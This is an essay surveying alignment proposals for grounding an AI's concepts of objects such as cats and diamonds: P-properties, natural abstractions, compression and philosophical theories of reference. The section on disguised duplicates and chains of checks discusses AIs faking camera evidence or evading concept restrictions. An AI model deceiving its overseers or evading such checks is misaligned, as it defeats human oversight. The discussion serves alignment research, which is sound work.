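The evidence better supports a narrower claim about physical scenes. Several leading video generators still violated the solidity principle in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 tests. But these systems are not language models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's poor result on IntPhys 2 dates from 2025, so neither finding shows what the best language models of late 2026 can do with a video of a hidden ball. Zhang and colleagues trained their own model much as Luo and colleagues recommend, but nobody has reported whether this made it more reliable at other kinds of tasks.

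## Building world-models out of simple object patterns

Children seem to build many of their later concepts on an early grasp of objects, with help from words and theories. An AI might build its world-model in a similar way, starting with simple patterns, such as object permanence and smooth motion, and adding more complicated variables a few at a time. People might then be able to find a cat or a diamond in the finished model, which would remove much of the pointers problem. The writer Q Home developed this suggestion in a forum comment and two longer posts, dated 4 February and 30 April 2025.

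### From ducks to atoms

Someone watching ducks on a lake will notice that they don't suddenly vanish, that they glide along connected paths, and that they seem to move in three-dimensional space. Each pattern helps predict the next moment of sensory data, so each is a small model. Q Home points out that these models are also useful when people try to explain what everything consists of. Nobody can see an atom with the naked eye, but people can picture one as a tiny thing that keeps existing and moves continuously through space, much like a duck. The comparison is less helpful in quantum mechanics, where, according to Q Home, things also feel less real.

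The whole argument can be set out in six steps. The first three come from the comment and the rest from the two posts.

1. People form small models of basic patterns in their sensory data, such as permanence, continuity and three-dimensional space.
2. They use these small models as pieces of larger ones that predict all of their sensory data.
3. The deep model therefore resembles the surface patterns, and the real objects behind the sensory data are easy to find in it.
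4. By default, people care only about things they could, in principle, easily understand or influence.
5. A few simple mathematical properties capture what makes a thing easy to understand or influence.
6. If an AI searches for a world-model whose variables have those properties, people will be able to find the things they care about in it.

The infant evidence supports the first step fairly well, and it doesn't matter for this argument whether infants learn the patterns or start with them. The second step is true of some concepts, but a student learns much of what "mass" means from a theory rather than from familiar objects. The third is partly a definition, since Q Home holds that reality contains real objects to the extent that deep models resemble the basic patterns. The most accurate physics may not resemble those patterns, so the argument needs the fourth step, which allows people to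 ignore the parts of physics that don't.

### Searching for the right variables

In the February version, the designers first choose some *P-properties*, simple features that mark a variable as easy for humans to follow or control, such as slow, smooth, continuous motion. They get these from ordinary activities, such as walking, moving things around or staying in one place for a while. The AI then looks for the world-model that contains the most variables with P-properties (P-variables).

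Patches in a camera image can also move smoothly, so a model of the image has some P-variables. Q Home expects a model of the world to have more, because many smoothly moving things never appear on camera. But the AI mustn't add useless variables to raise its score, and its models must be limited in size. Q Home leaves open what the right limit would be. One suggestion is to count how many P-variables contribute to a particular situation, instead of how many the model has in total.

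Q Home illustrates the search with an imaginary video game. The player sees a three-dimensional landscape and wants to push boxes to a certain spot. Everything in the landscape, including the boxes, consists of coloured balls the size of tennis balls. Forces hold the balls together, and the balls vary greatly in weight. Particles of light leave a sun and bounce off surfaces. As the player moves, the game feeds the player's coordinates into a pseudorandom number generator, whose output looks random, and uses the result to make balls swap places.

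| Level of the game | What it contains | How well it fits the P-properties |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | The flat picture the player sees | Partly: shapes slide smoothly but vanish at the edges |
| Ball structures | Boxes, hills and the player's character | Well: they last, and boxes go where the player pushes them |
| Individual balls | The parts of each structure | Badly: the swaps make them jump |
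| Waves of light | Patterns of many light particles | Badly: they move too fast to influence |
| Individual light particles | The parts of each wave | Badly: they are too fast and too numerous |

Q Home thinks an AI should be able to work out that it needs to care about ball structures. Because of the swaps, a box is no longer a fixed collection of balls. An object index attached to one ball could end up on a distant hill, while an index attached to the box would stay with the box. A search for smooth, lasting motion would find the box even though its parts keep changing.

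### Where the complexity limit matters

The screen is a stronger competitor than it appears in the table. Suppose four world-models predict the player's screen equally well, with the invented numbers below. "Length" is the length of the program that defines the model, and the score is the number of P-variables the model needs for its predictions, minus a penalty for each unit of length.

| Model | P-variables | Needed for prediction | Length | Score, penalty 0.1 | Score, penalty 0.5 |
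|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 12 | 12 | 40 | 8 | −8 |
| Screen plus 1,000 idle dots | 1,012 | 12 | 45 | 7.5 | −10.5 |
| Screen with each patch split into ten | 120 | 120 | 50 | 115 | 95 |
| Objects | 30 | 30 | 100 | 20 | −20 |

If the AI simply counts P-variables, it picks the model with the idle dots, which has 1,012. Penalising length doesn't help, because a short loop can create all the dots, and the model they belong to is still shorter than the objects model. Counting only the variables needed for prediction removes the dots from the count. The objects model then beats the plain screen model only if the length penalty is below 0.3, so the designers' choice of penalty determines whether the AI's ontology contains boxes or pictures of boxes.

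A model can also inflate its variable count by splitting its variables. If it stores each patch's position as the sum of ten smoothly changing numbers, removing any one of them spoils the prediction, so all 120 count. The designers could bring the count back to 12 by merging any group of variables that a single variable could replace.

But merging causes a problem in the camera room, where three animals produce three patches. Q Home argues that the real things must always outnumber the images, because sensory data is itself part of reality. The animal model would then have six P-variables (three animals and three patches), and the patch model would have three. The animals' positions determine the patches, though, so a rule strict enough to stop the cheating would probably remove the patches from the animal model's count. Both models would then have three P-variables, and any penalty on length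 would favour the shorter one, probably the patch model.

### From the most to the least comprehensible

The April version, *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* (Q Home, 2025), proposes ordering all variables from the most comprehensible, V₁, to the least, Vₙ, rather than depending on a count. The AI finds a world-model that uses only V₁ variables, then one that uses V₂ variables and predicts better, and so on. Later models can predict more because their variables have to meet fewer conditions. Anything the last model leaves out counts as noise, which the AI should predict as well as it can but whose inner workings nobody needs to understand.

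A green ball is easy to comprehend if it moves continuously, smoothly and slowly, and doesn't have countless separate parts. Q Home ranks how easily people can influence things by ordering actions by how easy they are to comprehend, then checking which actions correlate with changes in which variables. If a simple push changes where a box is, the box's position is easy to influence. Q Home calls this definition incomplete.

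For diamonds, the ordering puts images of diamonds and the clouds of atoms that people call diamonds at the top. Individual atoms rank lower because they are so small, and photons bouncing off a diamond rank lower still because they are so fast. Quantum entanglements between a diamond's atoms and other atoms come last. In the video game *Super Mario Bros.*, the position of Mario, the player's character, would rank high, while the value of a random number generator would rank low because it changes erratically and hardly responds to the player.

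A trick for cheating at video games shows both the appeal of the idea and a gap in it. A program called a memory scanner lists every number a game has stored. The player loses a life and discards all the numbers that didn't fall, then gains a life and discards those that didn't rise. After several rounds, only a few numbers are left. Q Home notes that these often include both the actual number of lives and the number displayed on the screen. The two rise and fall together, so watching longer won't show which is which. The player has to alter one of them and see whether the game still ends when it should.

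Images of diamonds and real diamonds tie for the top rank for much the same reason. Q Home relies on the later models in the sequence to separate them. In a reply to a comment, Q Home says that if a simple program describes dog-shaped patterns of pixels, another program with a very similar internal structure must describe the valuable physical things that cause those patterns, or else no such things exist. The dogs should then be easy to find in the second program. Q Home admits that this claim, which is central to the proposal, isn't obvious and depends on an analysis of human values.

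The sequence may also help with the labelling problem described earlier. A fairly limited AI that learns from labelled pictures may pick up the shape and texture of a dog, whereas a far more capable one may learn how the labelling process works and exploit it. An AI that kept its simpler models would still have the cruder concept, which is closer to what its teachers meant.

### Whether people care only about what they can follow

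Q Home defends the fourth step of the argument by saying that people cannot form preferences about things they cannot consider, and that new values grow out of older, simpler ones. In a footnote to *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, Q Home adds that people can easily influence things they don't know about. For example, cave dwellers didn't know about quantum waves, but they could easily change how many stone knives they had, which were made of quantum waves.

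Several commenters disagreed. TsviBT mentioned friendship, which involves caring about another mind that you never fully understand and that can always surprise you. David Manheim pointed out that people improved their cooking for thousands of years without understanding chemistry or the brain, by trying things and keeping what tasted good. He argued that being able to judge samples doesn't amount to understanding what makes them good, and that guesses based on the samples become less reliable the further they go from anything people have tried.

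Q Home replied to TsviBT that wanting a random number generator to produce a specific value may require knowledge that nobody has, but someone can want its procedure to stay the same without that knowledge. Similarly, someone can want a friend's mind to keep working in its own way without understanding how it works. This argument seems right, though limited, and would allow an AI to protect some things that neither it nor anyone else fully understands.

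The answer to Manheim is weaker. Q Home suggests treating the brain machinery that makes food taste good or a painting look beautiful as part of people's ability to comprehend. This makes the fourth step hard to refute but weakens the fifth, because slow, smooth motion has nothing to do with why a soup tastes good. *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* acknowledges the contradiction but argues that it doesn't defeat the argument. People have little control over their experiences and can't access each other's, so an AI should need to know very little about this machinery to avoid interfering with what people value.

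In that argument, Q Home has the modest goal of drawing a boundary around what people care about and having an AI leave it undisturbed while it does limited tasks. This doesn't require teaching the AI what makes a life good. Grounding concepts of cats and diamonds would require even less, because they could refer to things that are easy to track even if friendship and beauty never fit the pattern. The commenters' examples therefore weaken the general principle more than the part about objects.

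### Cells, paint and the choice of properties

A commenter on the February post objected that an AI might find the P-properties in atoms, quantum fields or individual cells. The objection was partly about beliefs and desires, since one could describe a particle as wanting to obey the laws of physics. Q Home replied that the method isn't meant to identify beliefs or desires. But the objection also applies to motion. A cell in a cat's skin lasts for days, holds together and moves smoothly with the cat, and a cat has an enormous number of cells. A search for as many P-variables as possible would select the cells over the cat unless the complexity limit prevented it.

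The April version avoids this by making size and speed relative to people. A chair ranks above a fly because it is bigger and slower, and above the Empire State Building because the building is too big to move or to see in detail. But many comparisons give mixed results. A train is faster and heavier than a dog, which lowers its rank, but it is more predictable because it runs on a track and has no brain. Whether it ranks above the dog depends on how much each property counts. *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* acknowledges that reducing many properties to one ranking involves arbitrary choices and loses information.

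The February commenter also thought the method left too much work to whoever specifies the properties, and would have preferred the environment to do more of the selecting. Q Home replied that the specifiers don't have to say what is good, only make real strawberries, pictures of strawberries and things that tend to occur with strawberries easy to tell apart. This is a smaller job, but it still includes choosing the properties, their weights and the complexity limit, and in the scoring example changing the limit alone changed the result.

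Charlie Steiner raised a related problem in April. How simple something is depends on the language that describes it, so a plan might be simple in the AI's terms and complicated in human ones. Q Home answered that there are several reasonable scales of simplicity, but that people and AIs share all of them. In Q Home's view, designers could start with properties that are clearly easy for people, relax them gradually, and reach everything people care about long before the limits of human understanding. This assumes that people and AIs do share these scales. A network that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits gives some reason to doubt that, since it predicted the orbits almost perfectly without representing anything like Newton's law.

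Steiner also objected that technology changes what is easy. Q Home had suggested that an AI asked to make cars pink should use paint, which involves things that are easy to follow, rather than arrange water droplets in the air to create an illusion. But paint is easy to use only because a large industry makes it. An agent starting with no technology might find it easier to manipulate people than to reproduce that industry, and once holograms became easy to produce, it might prefer those to paint. Q Home replied that how hard something is to understand is different from how many resources it takes, and that people can control how many resources the AI uses. This answers the objection about paint, but not the problem of deceptions that are easy to understand and take few resources, such as swinging a small screen in front of a camera, which requires only slow, smooth, continuous motion.

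### Disguised duplicates and a chain of checks

Q Home hopes to use the ordering to control what an AI does as well as what it models. A robot told to pile up stones in front of cameras could be limited to plans that use variables that are easy to follow, such as the stones' positions. Faking the video would normally involve more complicated variables, so the restriction would rule it out.

TsviBT doubted that anyone could tell which concepts a plan really depends on. An AI might replace a forbidden concept with a disguised duplicate, a different set of variables that serves the same purpose. Suppose designers prohibit plans that depend on what a guard believes. The AI could still track the guard's posture, gaze and the last thing the guard heard, and use a rule to predict from these when the gate will open. Each variable is simple and permitted, but together they work as a model of the guard's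 beliefs.

Q Home replied that the AI would have to write its concepts in a special language that let people measure their complexity, so it couldn't be an ordinary trained network. TsviBT answered that building an AI that is confined to such a language and still useful is close to the whole alignment problem. Q Home largely agreed, but argued that the ordering of variables at least indicates what the language should be like.

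A capable AI would also need variables that people can't check directly. Q Home proposes a chain of AIs, each slightly more complicated than the one before. People inspect the simplest, and each AI checks the next. If one AI treats a diamond as a basic object and the next models it as a cloud of atoms, the simpler AI finds the cloud that corresponds to its diamond and checks whether the other AI's plans would preserve it. *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* compares this to a series of slightly simplified copies of Einstein, ending in a village idiot, in which no copy can deceive the next.

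Q Home recognises that finding the right cloud of atoms is the ontology identification problem again. Small steps may make it easier, but a chain needs many of them. If each of 100 steps had a 99% chance of finding the right counterpart, and failures were independent, the chain would succeed only about 37% of the time. An earlier entry for the Alignment Research Center's prize also used a series of gradually more complex predictors. The organisers objected that there might be fundamentally different ways to predict the world, with no gradual route between them. Q Home says the principle could be used to prove that such a gap won't occur, but gives no proof.

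### Describing a diamond by its structure

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already considered how to search an AI's world-model for a diamond without knowing where the AI had stored it. Arbital suggests limiting the AI to hypotheses in a language that people can read, such as a network of causes and effects that unfolds over time. This language could still describe any pattern of sensory data that a computer can produce. People could then search for the carbon atoms in a diamond, which would appear as small things, each made of six parts of one kind, six of another and six of a third, and each linked to four similar things at the corners of a tetrahedron. If the AI later changed how it represented the world, people could run the same search again.

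This picks out the target better than P-properties do, because a diamond and a pebble move the same way and differ only in structure. But the searcher must know some chemistry and guess how the AI would represent it. The entry also warns that even in a readable language, the best hypothesis might be a network that simulates another, unreadable program. If several structures fit the description, the entry recommends that the AI ask its programmers which one they meant.

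Q Home presents the principle as a reason to expect that a suitable language exists. The two methods could work together, with P-properties selecting a model that contains lasting, solid things and a structural description selecting the diamonds among them. Neither method yet includes a way to connect a model's different levels of detail. The Arbital entry gives the example of an agent that thinks about wings when it designs an aeroplane and about atoms when it does chemistry. When Yudkowsky wrote the entry, nobody had proposed a way to do probability theory with a map that has several levels, even with unlimited computing power.

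### Natural abstractions

The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which John Wentworth hopes is true, holds that many different kinds of mind would learn roughly the same high-level concepts because the physical world favours those concepts. Natural latents, the variables that Wentworth and David Lorell proved can be translated between models, are part of an attempt to make the hypothesis precise.

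In *The Plan* (2025), John Wentworth explains the idea with a box of gas. Each collision between molecules magnifies any error in an observer's knowledge of their motion. If every collision multiplied the error by ten, an error of one part in 10²⁰ would become as large as the motion itself after 20 collisions. Soon only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box would still help a person, or even a superintelligent machine, predict what the gas will do.

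P-properties would be a poor guide to the example of a gas's energy, which has no shape and follows no path, although anyone can change it with a flame. Conversely, Q Home isn't sure that "objects that are easy to manipulate with the hand" is a natural abstraction, but thinks that an AI with a mechanical hand would find it natural because moving such objects would be among its simplest actions. Q Home's principle requires only that human concepts have simple descriptions in terms of what people can follow and do, not that different minds converge on the same concepts.

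Wentworth's programme has proved more, but a lot is missing. By the end of 2025, its results showed which information remains useful across long times and distances. According to Wentworth, there was much less progress on how a mind should represent that information, what laws connect the resulting variables, or how to fill in realistic details from a high-level description. How a trained network comes to store such concepts was even less settled.

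One unconvinced reader of that update argued that love, humour and perhaps consciousness may be natural concepts only for minds built like human ones. This objection is weak for cups. The same reader also complained that the theory treats a particular rigid body and a cluster such as "tree" as the same sort of thing. Cups do raise that problem, because following a particular object and recognising its kind seem to be separate abilities, at least in infants.

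### A world-model without an agent

A third approach would produce a readable world-model that has no goals. Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, proposes compressing a large, varied dataset as far as possible. The shortest description should contain little repetition, so it should store what many details have in common as a high-level variable. To keep the result readable, Ruthenis would measure length in a language people understand, such as the programming language Python. The compressor could create a stranger language, but it would have to define that language in Python, and the shortest definition should consist of small steps that a person could follow.

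Compression suggests an answer to the question of limits that Q Home left open. In the scoring example, suppose the models no longer predict equally well, and each must store corrections for its errors. The screen model needs three units of corrections per hour of play, because boxes keep appearing unexpectedly when the player turns round. The objects model needs one. After 10 hours, the screen model and its corrections take up 40 + 30 = 70 units, and the objects model and its corrections take up 100 + 10 = 110. After 100 hours, the totals are 340 and 200. The objects model has the smaller total after 30 hours, without anyone having to choose a penalty. Idle dots and split patches would only add to the length. But this works only if the objects model predicts better. When two models make identical predictions, compression favours the shorter program, even if it is the one with patches.

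Ruthenis divides the task into three problems. The first is learning a high-level variable from many examples of the same structure, and its theory is the most advanced of the three. The second is harder because structures move around. The light-sensitive cells in an eye respond to a cat at one moment and a sofa at the next, so no fixed rule can connect particular cells to the cat. In 2025, Ruthenis had a conceptual understanding of this problem but no formal treatment. The third problem is deciding which pieces of data are examples of the same structure, and Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas about it.

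These last two problems are circular, because a learner must group its data to discover what cats are but needs to know what cats are to do the grouping. Infants may avoid this because their object principles let them treat the changing patterns on their retinas as views of one lasting thing before they know what kind of thing it is. Similar rules could give a compressor its first groups, which is probably the most direct use for infant-like expectations in this approach.

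Commenters questioned whether a world-model can do without an agent. One pointed out that there is no end to what one could learn about wrinkled shirts, so learning has no direction unless something wants particular knowledge. Ruthenis replied that people could provide the direction by choosing the data. Another observed that agents shape much of the world, so an accurate model would have to simulate them, which might be dangerous. Ruthenis considers this one of the main ways the plan could fail and suggests leaving agents out of the data where possible, for example by modelling only biology. A researcher in program induction doubted that the plan offered anything that field had not tried. Ruthenis answered that the plan would draw on other work, including natural abstractions, information theory and recent advances in deep learning, rather than extend the field's existing tools.

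### Formal results and trained networks

Q Home's principle has not been formalized or tested experimentally. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel suggested starting from the Kolmogorov structure function, which measures how narrowly a program of a given length can describe a set containing the data. Q Home objected that for a long video of dogs, this would compare sets of videos without identifying which part of a program represents the dog. Q Home also doesn't know how to apply the idea directly to neural networks, which is a serious drawback because nearly all capable AI systems use them.

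The February commenter warned that starting with small artificial worlds often lets a researcher bypass the hard parts without noticing. The worlds that Fränken and colleagues used, for example, contained only a grid, so success there couldn't show whether a search for simple programs would select an object over its image.

The alternative is to train a network in the usual way and look for the concepts afterwards. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes early success with an artificially simple network of 512 neurons. Researchers used other AIs to map combinations of its neurons to concepts, including one for "God". By 2024–2025, researchers were confused again, and in late 2026 they still had no complete account of the concepts inside a large trained network. This makes building a readable model from the start more attractive, but it doesn't show that anyone can build one as capable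 as the networks it would replace.

Finding a concept also doesn't guarantee that people can use it to direct the system. Wentworth's plan is to find a suitable target among an AI's internal concepts and redirect the AI's search towards it. *Searching for Goals* tried something similar on a small scale with an agent trained to play the game Craftax. Simple linear probes, which look for a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to each goal, couldn't be used to make the agent pursue a different goal. Changing the network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, worked better. Similarly, people couldn't steer an agent using a P-variable that they could read but that played no part in its choices.

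## What reference requires beyond tracking an object

Suppose a variable in an AI system's world-model tracks a cat across a room, even while the cat is hidden behind a sofa. The variable also tracks the light that bounces off the cat, the pattern this light makes on the camera's sensor, and everything else in the causal chain from the cat to the variable. Something besides tracking must therefore make the variable refer to the cat rather than to the pattern.

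A theory of reference has to explain which responses are mistakes. A person with a concept of cats can mistake a lifelike photograph for a cat. If the concept were of cat-like patterns, the photograph would be a good example of it, and the person would be right. Showing that a picture fools a system therefore doesn't settle whether its concept is of cats or of cat-like patterns.

### Causes, and the steps in between

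*Causal theories* start from the idea that a mental state is about dogs because dogs cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes difficulties with this idea. A fox in poor light can cause the same state, so the state might mean "dog or fox". In that case, nobody could mistake a fox for a dog. The state might also mean the patterns on the retina, since dogs cause it only through those patterns.

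Fred Dretske proposed that a state acquires the function of indicating dogs through learning. During training, the learner meets real dogs in good conditions, and after training, a response to a fox counts as an error. Jerry Fodor objected that the same fox would have produced the same response on the last day of training, so the learner might just as well have learned "dog or fox". Adding that the teacher meant "dog" doesn't help, because the theory is supposed to explain meaning without assuming that someone already means something.

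On Fodor's own theory, a state is about the trigger that its other triggers depend on. Foxes trigger the state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped triggering it, foxes would stop too, but dogs could still trigger it if foxes stopped. The state is therefore about dogs. But the theory gives a different result if every dog triggers the state through a single visual pattern. Dogs would stop triggering the state if the pattern did, but the pattern would still trigger it if dogs came to look different, so the state would mean the pattern. Real dogs produce many different sights and sounds, and the state's response to dogs doesn't depend on any one of them. There may then be no basic connection on which all the others depend, in which case the theory gives the state no meaning.

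An infant's object index carries information about both an object and the object's image, so a causal theory of reference alone doesn't give it a definite referent. The index does have one advantage over a concept tied to a particular look, because it stays with an object that changes colour. To refer to a cat, an AI system would need a variable that followed the animal rather than its usual appearance. If somebody shaved the cat and glued the fur to a toy, the variable would have to stay with the cat.

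### What a state is for

The height of the mercury in a glass tube depends on both temperature and atmospheric pressure. Which of them it measures depends on what people use it for. According to *teleological theories*, a mental state is similarly about whatever it has the function of indicating, but natural selection or learning gives it that function instead of users.

In one thought experiment, rabbits have neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. These rabbits survive more often, so the neurons spread. Fodor objected that the neurons also fire at things that merely look like dogs, so selection might have favoured sensitivity to look-alikes. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander answered that only dogs eat rabbits, so dogs explain why the neurons spread. Nicholas Agar pointed out that the best explanation might mention predators of a certain sort rather than dogs in particular.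 Millikan and Neander's reply seems to rule out look-alikes, but it doesn't settle whether the neurons refer to dogs or to predators of that sort.

Millikan looks at what the rest of the organism does with a signal. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, lecture notes on her view, explains this with bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets line up with magnetic north, which leads the bacteria away from oxygen-rich water that would poison them. They help the bacteria only in this way, so on this view they represent the way to safety rather than the magnetic field, even though oxygen doesn't affect where they point.

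By this standard, an infant's object index probably refers to bodies. Bodies, unlike patches on the retina, can feed, block or injure an animal, so natural selection would tend to favour a system that uses the patches to keep track of bodies.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a system's internal states refer to things if they have the right causal and informational relations to the world and a history of selection that gave them the function of carrying this information. Training is a kind of selection, and they think language models can meet both conditions, even without images or a body. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that these conditions only add another description of grounding, while the model itself still needs to be grounded. This asks too much of a theory, which can be right about which systems are grounded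 without grounding them.

A more serious worry is that training a network to predict video selects only for accurate frames, because the network's settings change when a predicted frame differs from the real one. A real dog can kill a rabbit, but only frames affect the network's training. Tracking a cat could still be a variable's function if that is how the network predicts frames correctly, just as a heart's function is to pump blood because that keeps the animal alive. But tracking a patch of the image would often have earned the same score. To give a variable the function of tracking cats, the training would have to include cases in which a cat and its image don't correspond and the mismatch affects the outcome.

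Function also doesn't solve Quine's "gavagai" puzzle. In the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a commenter points out that any causal or functional relation between a mental state and cows also holds between that state and undetached cow parts. The object principles do help here, as they did with the rabbit.

### Seeing the same thing from different places

People see a square table as the same square table from every seat in the room, even though each seat produces a different retinal image. Tyler Burge holds that this ability, called *perceptual constancy*, distinguishes perception from a mere response to stimulation. Adams and Maher explain and criticise this idea in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*.

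Any one image could have come from many different objects. The visual system narrows these down by automatically ignoring causes that are rare in its usual surroundings, such as tables that change shape as someone walks past. Frogs, for example, respond to the real size of things, although researchers once thought they snapped at any small dark spot moving across the retina. A 1 cm fly at a distance of 10 cm and a 10 cm plate at 1 metre make images of the same size, but a frog will normally try to eat only the fly. Because the visual system ignores rare causes, it can be wrong when the surroundings are unusual.

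Burge rejects purely functional theories of representation because a state can be useful without being accurate. A rabbit that freezes at every rustle as if it were a dog may outlive one that waits to be sure, even though it is usually wrong. In Burge's view, perceptual constancy gives a state conditions under which it is accurate, because the state distinguishes how things are from how they happen to affect the senses.

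Infants seem to pass this test. When sitting in a moving chair, they grouped the parts of a rod by its motion in the room, not by the motion of its image. ADEPT, the model with a physics engine, also passes because it represents positions in a scene. A system that tracks patches in the camera image fails. If Burge is right, when ADEPT processes a recording of a ball, it is mistaken about a ball rather than correct about a picture.

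Adams and Maher don't think constancy is enough. The pattern a table produces on the retina is as real as the table, so responding to the table rather than the pattern doesn't amount to separating appearance from reality. A sphere also has the same outline from every side, and it would be odd if that meant people represented cubes but not spheres. They add that a system must be able to change its behaviour in response to its own inaccuracy. A window that should be shut does not meet this condition, because somebody else has to shut it.

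An object index doesn't obviously meet this requirement either, though the infant who has one might. To meet it, an AI system would have to discover that what it had identified as a cat was a photograph, treat this as an error and change how it identified cats. The aim of the correction also matters, because a system that aimed only to detect cat-like patterns would correct itself too, but by looking for better patterns.

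### Pointing and paying attention

People can pick out one speck among countless identical specks on a beach. No description would single out that speck, and a description would still have to be connected to it. Pylyshyn (2001), in *Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision*, argues that concepts defined only by other concepts would never refer to anything in the world. They need a direct connection to things, which the object index provides through cause and effect. Action also needs this connection, since a person can reach only for a particular thing, not for "something red".

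An infant's index meets this standard by definition, but it can't be wrong, because it doesn't represent its target *as* anything. Pylyshyn says that indexes attach to clusters of visual features, which are usually reliable counterparts of physical objects in our kind of world. An index on a shape on a monitor therefore picks out that shape and doesn't misrepresent it as a cup.

An AI system could easily meet the standard. Pylyshyn suggests a simple rule that counts two clusters at successive moments as the same if most elements of the first are still present in the second. A short program could apply this rule to camera frames. It would point to things as a finger does, but it could not distinguish a cat from a film of a cat.

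In *Reference and Consciousness*, Campbell (2002) argues that people can think about the things they see because they consciously attend to them. In a review with the same title, Brinck explains that Campbell takes experience to be a relation between a person and the object itself. If so, someone watching a film of a cup presumably doesn't have that relation to a cup, however lifelike the film. Brinck accepts that conscious attention matters but doubts Campbell's account of how. Attention mostly works unconsciously, and early on it selects a cluster of features that needn't match any solid object.

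If Spelke is right that core knowledge is unconscious, the index alone does not meet Campbell's requirement, though the infant as a whole may. To meet it, an AI system would have to be conscious of what its cameras showed. Researchers have no agreed test for that, so the account gives designers little guidance.

### Where the object principles go wrong

*Ramiro's Challenges* points out that the object principles aren't strictly true. They describe how the world would have to be for a system of object indexes to work perfectly. The table lists some ways the actual world differs.

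| Case | What the principles pick out | What would repair the error |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic photograph | The page, though the pictured thing may look solid | Touch, and later an understanding of pictures |
| Chick's virtual companion | A lasting body beyond the monitor | Contact, warmth or food |
| Faked video | Every body the video seems to show | Evidence from outside the video |
| Water and sand | The container or a single grain | A concept of stuff, measured by amount |
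| Shadow | Nothing, or a thin body if motion is the only clue | A check for solidity |
| Body that replaces its atoms | The same body throughout | Usually nothing |
| Quantum particles | Nothing, or imaginary tiny balls | A theory with different rules for counting |
| Money | Coins and notes | Knowledge of rules and debts |
| Pain | A wound or a grimacing face | A concept of experience |

### Pictures and screens

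In *Grasping the Nature of Pictures*, DeLoache and colleagues (1998) reported that nine-month-olds touched pictured objects as if they were real and tried to pick them up off the page. Babies in the United States and the Ivory Coast did this, although infants can tell a real object from a picture of it.

When an infant reaches for a printed rattle, the object principles don't explain the mistake, if it is one. The rattle lies flat on the page and moves with it, so under the cohesion principle it is part of the page. Shading and perspective must make it look like a separate object.

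Ziemer, Plumert and Pick (2012), in *To Grasp or Not to Grasp*, found less confusion. Infants of the same age mostly rubbed or patted whatever was on the page, including blobs of colour. They grasped at realistic photographs more than at outlines, blobs or blank pages, but only 24% grasped exclusively at the photographs. In a second experiment, glass covered both real objects and photographs so that they felt the same, and infants grasped more at the real objects. They apparently saw a difference in what they could do with each, and much of what looks like an attempt to pick up a picture may be exploration. By about 18 months, children who learn a new word from a picture take it to refer to the real thing.

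The chicks' companion was an image on a monitor, and they tried to rejoin it as they would a hen. If the internal state guiding this behavior gets its function from evolution, the state is about something like a mother, and the chick is wrong to apply it to the image. If the state gets its function from the chick's own learning, it is about the image, since the chick has never followed anything else, and the chick has identified its companion correctly.

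A third possible answer is that the chick referred to a virtual object that really did persist. The game engine that ran the virtual room presumably kept a record of the object's position while a virtual screen hid it, and the chick's behaviour depended on that record through the monitor. All three answers fit the chick's movements equally well.

The balls in a faked video can satisfy every principle by holding together, following connected paths, stopping at walls and moving only when something touches them. Checking the principles won't reveal the fake, because the forger used them to decide what to draw. A viewer who steps to one side may notice that nearby things don't shift against the background as they should. If the display adjusts to the viewer's position, the viewer has to touch the screen, look behind it or ask where the video came from.

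### Stuff, shadows and changing bodies

Experience can stop infants from treating something as an object even when it looks like one. Pylyshyn describes experiments by Wen-Chi Chiang and Karen Wynn in which eight-month-olds kept track of a pile that went behind a screen, but not if they had first seen somebody take it apart and put it back together. This was sensible, since the pile was a collection. But somebody who wants to keep a litre of water needs a concept that the object system doesn't supply, because the water can split into ten puddles and still all be there, or evaporate while the glass stays in one piece.

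A system that took a moving shadow for an object might count a cat and its shadow as two animals. A box in their path would show the difference, because the cat has to go round it or climb over it, while the shadow bends across it. This test depends on solidity, so it is worrying that V-JEPA learned continuity but showed no reliable gain for solidity.

The principles work surprisingly well when a body's material changes. Suppose a body replaces a random 1% of its atoms each week. About half of the original atoms are left after 69 weeks, and about 1% after 460. But the body keeps 99% of its atoms from one week to the next, and it never breaks up or leaves its path. It counts as one thing under the principles, just as people regard a cat as one thing. The principles would mislead only someone who cared about the material, such as a museum that wanted a ship's original planks. By then the planks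 might be in a second ship, which as a whole has no connected path back to the first.

Tracking fails in a more basic way for quantum particles. On most interpretations of quantum mechanics, an electron has no definite path between measurements, so continuity can't establish that an electron detected now is the same one detected earlier. It is even doubtful whether such particles have individual identities. If two ordinary balls are each equally likely to be in either of two boxes, there are four arrangements, and two of them put one ball in each box, so the probability of that outcome is 1/2. With two identical photons and two possible states, swapping the photons doesn't produce a new arrangement, so there are only three. If all three are equally likely, the probability of one photon in each state is 1/3. Physicists need this way of counting to get the right predictions. When two identical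 balls go behind a screen, there is a fact about which came out where even if an observer doesn't know it, but there seems to be no such fact for photons.

This needn't undermine a concept of cats, because quantum mechanics predicts that things the size of cats will follow nearly continuous paths. But it means the object principles, which describe how some large collections behave, can't be the basic rules of an accurate world-model.

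### Things that are not bodies

When somebody transfers £50 between bank accounts, one balance falls and another rises, but no particular pounds move between them. An agent that looked for money by looking for physical objects would find coins and notes, and might protect a banknote that its issuer had withdrawn years ago. Money depends on what people accept and who owes what to whom, so a concept of it has to include people and their rules.

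Pain is different again. Adams and Maher imagine a man who hunts for scorpions, swings a net at a plastic one and then sits on a real one. His visual experience of the plastic scorpion was inaccurate, but his pain is neither accurate nor inaccurate. For the person in pain, anything that feels exactly like pain is pain, and there is no hidden thing that the feeling might misrepresent.

An observer can still mistake a show of pain for real pain, because an actor can grimace without being hurt. But an AI that looked for a physical object behind the grimace might settle on damaged tissue. It would then ignore people who feel pain in a limb they have lost, and respond to harmless damage that nobody feels. The usual danger is that a system will prioritize an appearance over the thing behind it, but with pain, what matters is how things seem to the sufferer.

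### Acting on the thing

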